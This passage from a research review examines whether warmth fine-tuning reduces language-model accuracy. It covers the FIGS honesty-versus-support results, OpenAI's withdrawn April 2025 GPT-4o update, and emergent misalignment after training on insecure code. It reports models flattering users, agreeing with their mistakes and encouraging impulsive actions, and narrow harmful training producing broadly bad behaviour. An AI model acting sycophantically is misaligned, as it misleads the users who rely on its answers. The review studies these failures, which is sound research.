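4. When the training data resemble the tests, most of the loss disappears, even with warm replies.
5. The mismatch between data and tests is therefore the main cause, and the warmth is not.

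The second premise is doubtful because the original replies aren't neutral. They have ChatGPT's tone, and training on them lowered the empathy score in all three models. They also come from an early version of ChatGPT, so imitating them might make a newer model worse on any subject. The fourth premise is weaker evidence than it looks, because fine-tuning on a benchmark's training questions would tend to protect scores on that benchmark. The matched experiment also has no version with a neutral tone.

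One reply in the preprint does fit the idea of a mismatch. Asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in 2000, the warm Mistral model apologised for "the mix-up earlier", though the preprint shows no earlier message, and then gave the wrong name. A model trained on long chats may well respond to a single question as if it came partway through a chat.

### Why the results may both be right

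The experiments differ in ways that could explain much of the disagreement. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations, a larger LoRA adapter and twice the learning rate, although they went through the data once instead of twice. Heavier training could cause general damage that hides a smaller effect of warmth. Their models were also all small. The only model of that size in the earlier study was Llama-8B. It lost general knowledge as well and had no cold version for comparison, and some of its extra errors probably had little to do with warmth.

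The format of the questions matters too. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, which give a warm reply little room to stray from the facts. Ibrahim and colleagues also found almost no loss on multiple-choice questions, except in Llama-8B, and the extra errors appeared in free-text answers. TriviaQA is the only knowledge test that both studies ran in free text. The warm versions of Llama and Qwen3 each scored 4 points lower on it than the versions trained on original replies, but the warm version of DeepSeek scored 9 points higher. Shi and colleagues required an exact match with the expected answer, which can penalise a correct but chatty reply.

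Their sycophancy test had almost no room to detect an increase, because the untrained models already chose the user's answer about 95 percent of the time. The test also asked for opinions on philosophy, politics and language research after the user had stated a view, so it provides little evidence about whether warmth increases agreement with factual mistakes.

Shi and colleagues did test emotional questions, by adding happy, sad, angry or desperate sentences to questions from ten benchmarks. Across TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, the added emotion lowered the warm models' scores by at most 5 points, about as much as it lowered the untrained models' scores. This is evidence against warm models being especially vulnerable to emotional questions, but these models had trained on the matched data, and the researchers did not separately test users who were both sad and mistaken.

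System prompts offer further evidence because they leave the weights unchanged, so a mismatch in training data cannot explain their effects. When Shi and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a version of the warmth prompt from the earlier study, its score fell from 74 to 58 percent on TruthfulQA and from 55 to 43 percent on MedQA, but rose from 39 to 65 percent on GSM8K. GPT-4o mini lost only 1 or 2 points on TruthfulQA and MedQA, but its TriviaQA score fell from 73 to 62 percent. The comparison prompt told the models to focus on accuracy and the warm one did not, so these losses may not be due to warmth alone. Still, they are hard to explain if only the training data matter.

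The cold control suggests that warmth itself probably reduces accuracy in larger models answering in free text. The evidence from original replies makes it just as likely that the accuracy losses in small models come partly from fine-tuning in general.

### An experiment to separate the causes

The easiest useful next step would be to train Llama-70B and Qwen-32B on the original ShareGPT replies, using the warmth study's settings, and then ask them the same questions in free text. If they made as many errors as the warm models, there would be little reason to blame warmth for the errors.

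A fuller experiment would vary the tone and the source of the training data separately. Researchers would collect ShareGPT replies and the model's own replies to the same requests. GPT-4o would rewrite both sets twice, once warmly and once as a plain paraphrase in the original tone. The paraphrases would show whether rewriting causes errors by itself. If warmth causes the errors, models trained on the warm versions should do worse than those trained on the paraphrases, whichever source is used. The cause could also be a mismatch between the training data and what the model already writes, which would be much smaller for its own replies. In that case, models trained on the ShareGPT versions should do worse in either tone. If both contribute, the design would show how much each does.

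### Warmth without agreement

Warmth is less of a problem if a model can acknowledge a feeling without accepting the claim that comes with it. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) scored honesty and support separately. A simulated user talked with each of eight recent models for five messages, either pressing for a favoured conclusion or looking for understanding. An LLM judge marked the model as failing on honesty if, for example, it gave way without new evidence or praised the user excessively. The judge marked it as failing on support if it ignored or distorted what the user had shared, or overrode the user's choices.

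| System prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash: honesty failures | Support failures | GPT-6 Astra: honesty failures | Support failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Puts accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Asks for accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

The accuracy prompt made the models much more honest but often cold. The combined prompt kept a good part of that gain with almost no failures of support. A test that scored only sycophancy would have rated the cold models best. The researchers tuned the combined prompt by hand against the same scoring rules, so it may do worse elsewhere. Still, it shows that current models can be warm and give in to users less often than they do by default. Whether SFT can produce the same combination is a separate question. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest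 disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists.

A developer may also make a model agree with users more without trying to change its tone. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that preference data with seemingly neutral content can make a model more sycophantic, depending on which models wrote the preferred and rejected replies. The paper recommends taking both kinds of reply from models that are about equally sycophantic. For the retailer, that would mean checking where its blunt and padded examples come from, as well as reading them. The experiments covered only models with seven or eight billion parameters, and only factual multiple-choice questions.

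### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April, changed the system prompt on 27 April to limit the harm, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

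The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reinforcement learning reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made things worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable replies. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

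OpenAI's tests missed the model's sycophancy. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. No evaluation required for release measured it either. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' unease, and later called that the wrong decision.

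The case shows that changes in tone and agreement can occur together in a widely used product, and that testers can notice the tone first. Warmth did not necessarily cause the agreement, since a reward for user approval can encourage both directly. OpenAI also describes no version trained without the ratings, so how much the ratings contributed is an informed guess, as with the Nerdy reward and the goblins.

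Sycophancy probably doesn't begin with user ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested three open models at each major stage of training and found that sycophancy was usually well established by the end of pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences. If GPT-4o developed in a similar way, the ratings strengthened a tendency it already had.

### Less stable roles

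Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at playing roles that the training never mentioned. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) examines this in GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models. In emergent misalignment, training on narrow harmful material, such as code with security flaws, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. The researchers trained one version of each model on insecure code and a control version on secure code.

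Every version then answered 30 questions about morality in each of 100 roles, including a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. The answers were ratings from 0 to 5, and the models gave each one ten times. Costa and Vicente define robustness as

Robustness = 1 ÷ average standard deviation of the repeated ratings

If that average rose from 0.1 to 0.4, robustness would fall from 10 to 2.5, or by 75 percent, which was the average fall after training on insecure code. After training on secure code, robustness fell by an average of 60 percent, which corresponds to a spread about 2.5 times as large as before. Most of the loss of stability therefore also occurred with harmless data.

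When answers varied, they tended to vary by more after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. About 70 percent of the answers that varied after secure code did so by a single point on the scale, while 49 to 74 percent of those after insecure code, depending on the model, varied by two points or more. The models trained on insecure code also chose extreme ratings more often. In GPT-4o, the share of answers at 0 or 5 rose from 19 percent to 73 percent after insecure code, compared with 48 percent after secure code.

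A general loss of ability does not seem to explain the instability. None of the four models scored statistically detectably lower on MMLU, and all three versions of GPT-4o made no mistakes when looking up numbers in a table and replying in the same format. The percentages may overstate the instability, though. The researchers used a temperature of 0.1, at which models nearly always give the same answer to a repeated prompt, so a small absolute change in spread can produce a large percentage fall in robustness.

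The strength of the training probably matters too. In one Qwen model, training on secure code, the control, reduced the coherence of ordinary replies from 98.8 to 45.6 out of 100. In another experiment with a lower learning rate and larger batches, training two Qwen models on good medical advice reduced robustness by 26 percent, while training on harmful datasets reduced it by 38 to 47 percent.

These are questionnaire ratings, and none of the models was being trained in a style. A retailer whose model also has to answer as a repairman would need to collect repeated replies in that role before and after style training and compare how blunt they are.
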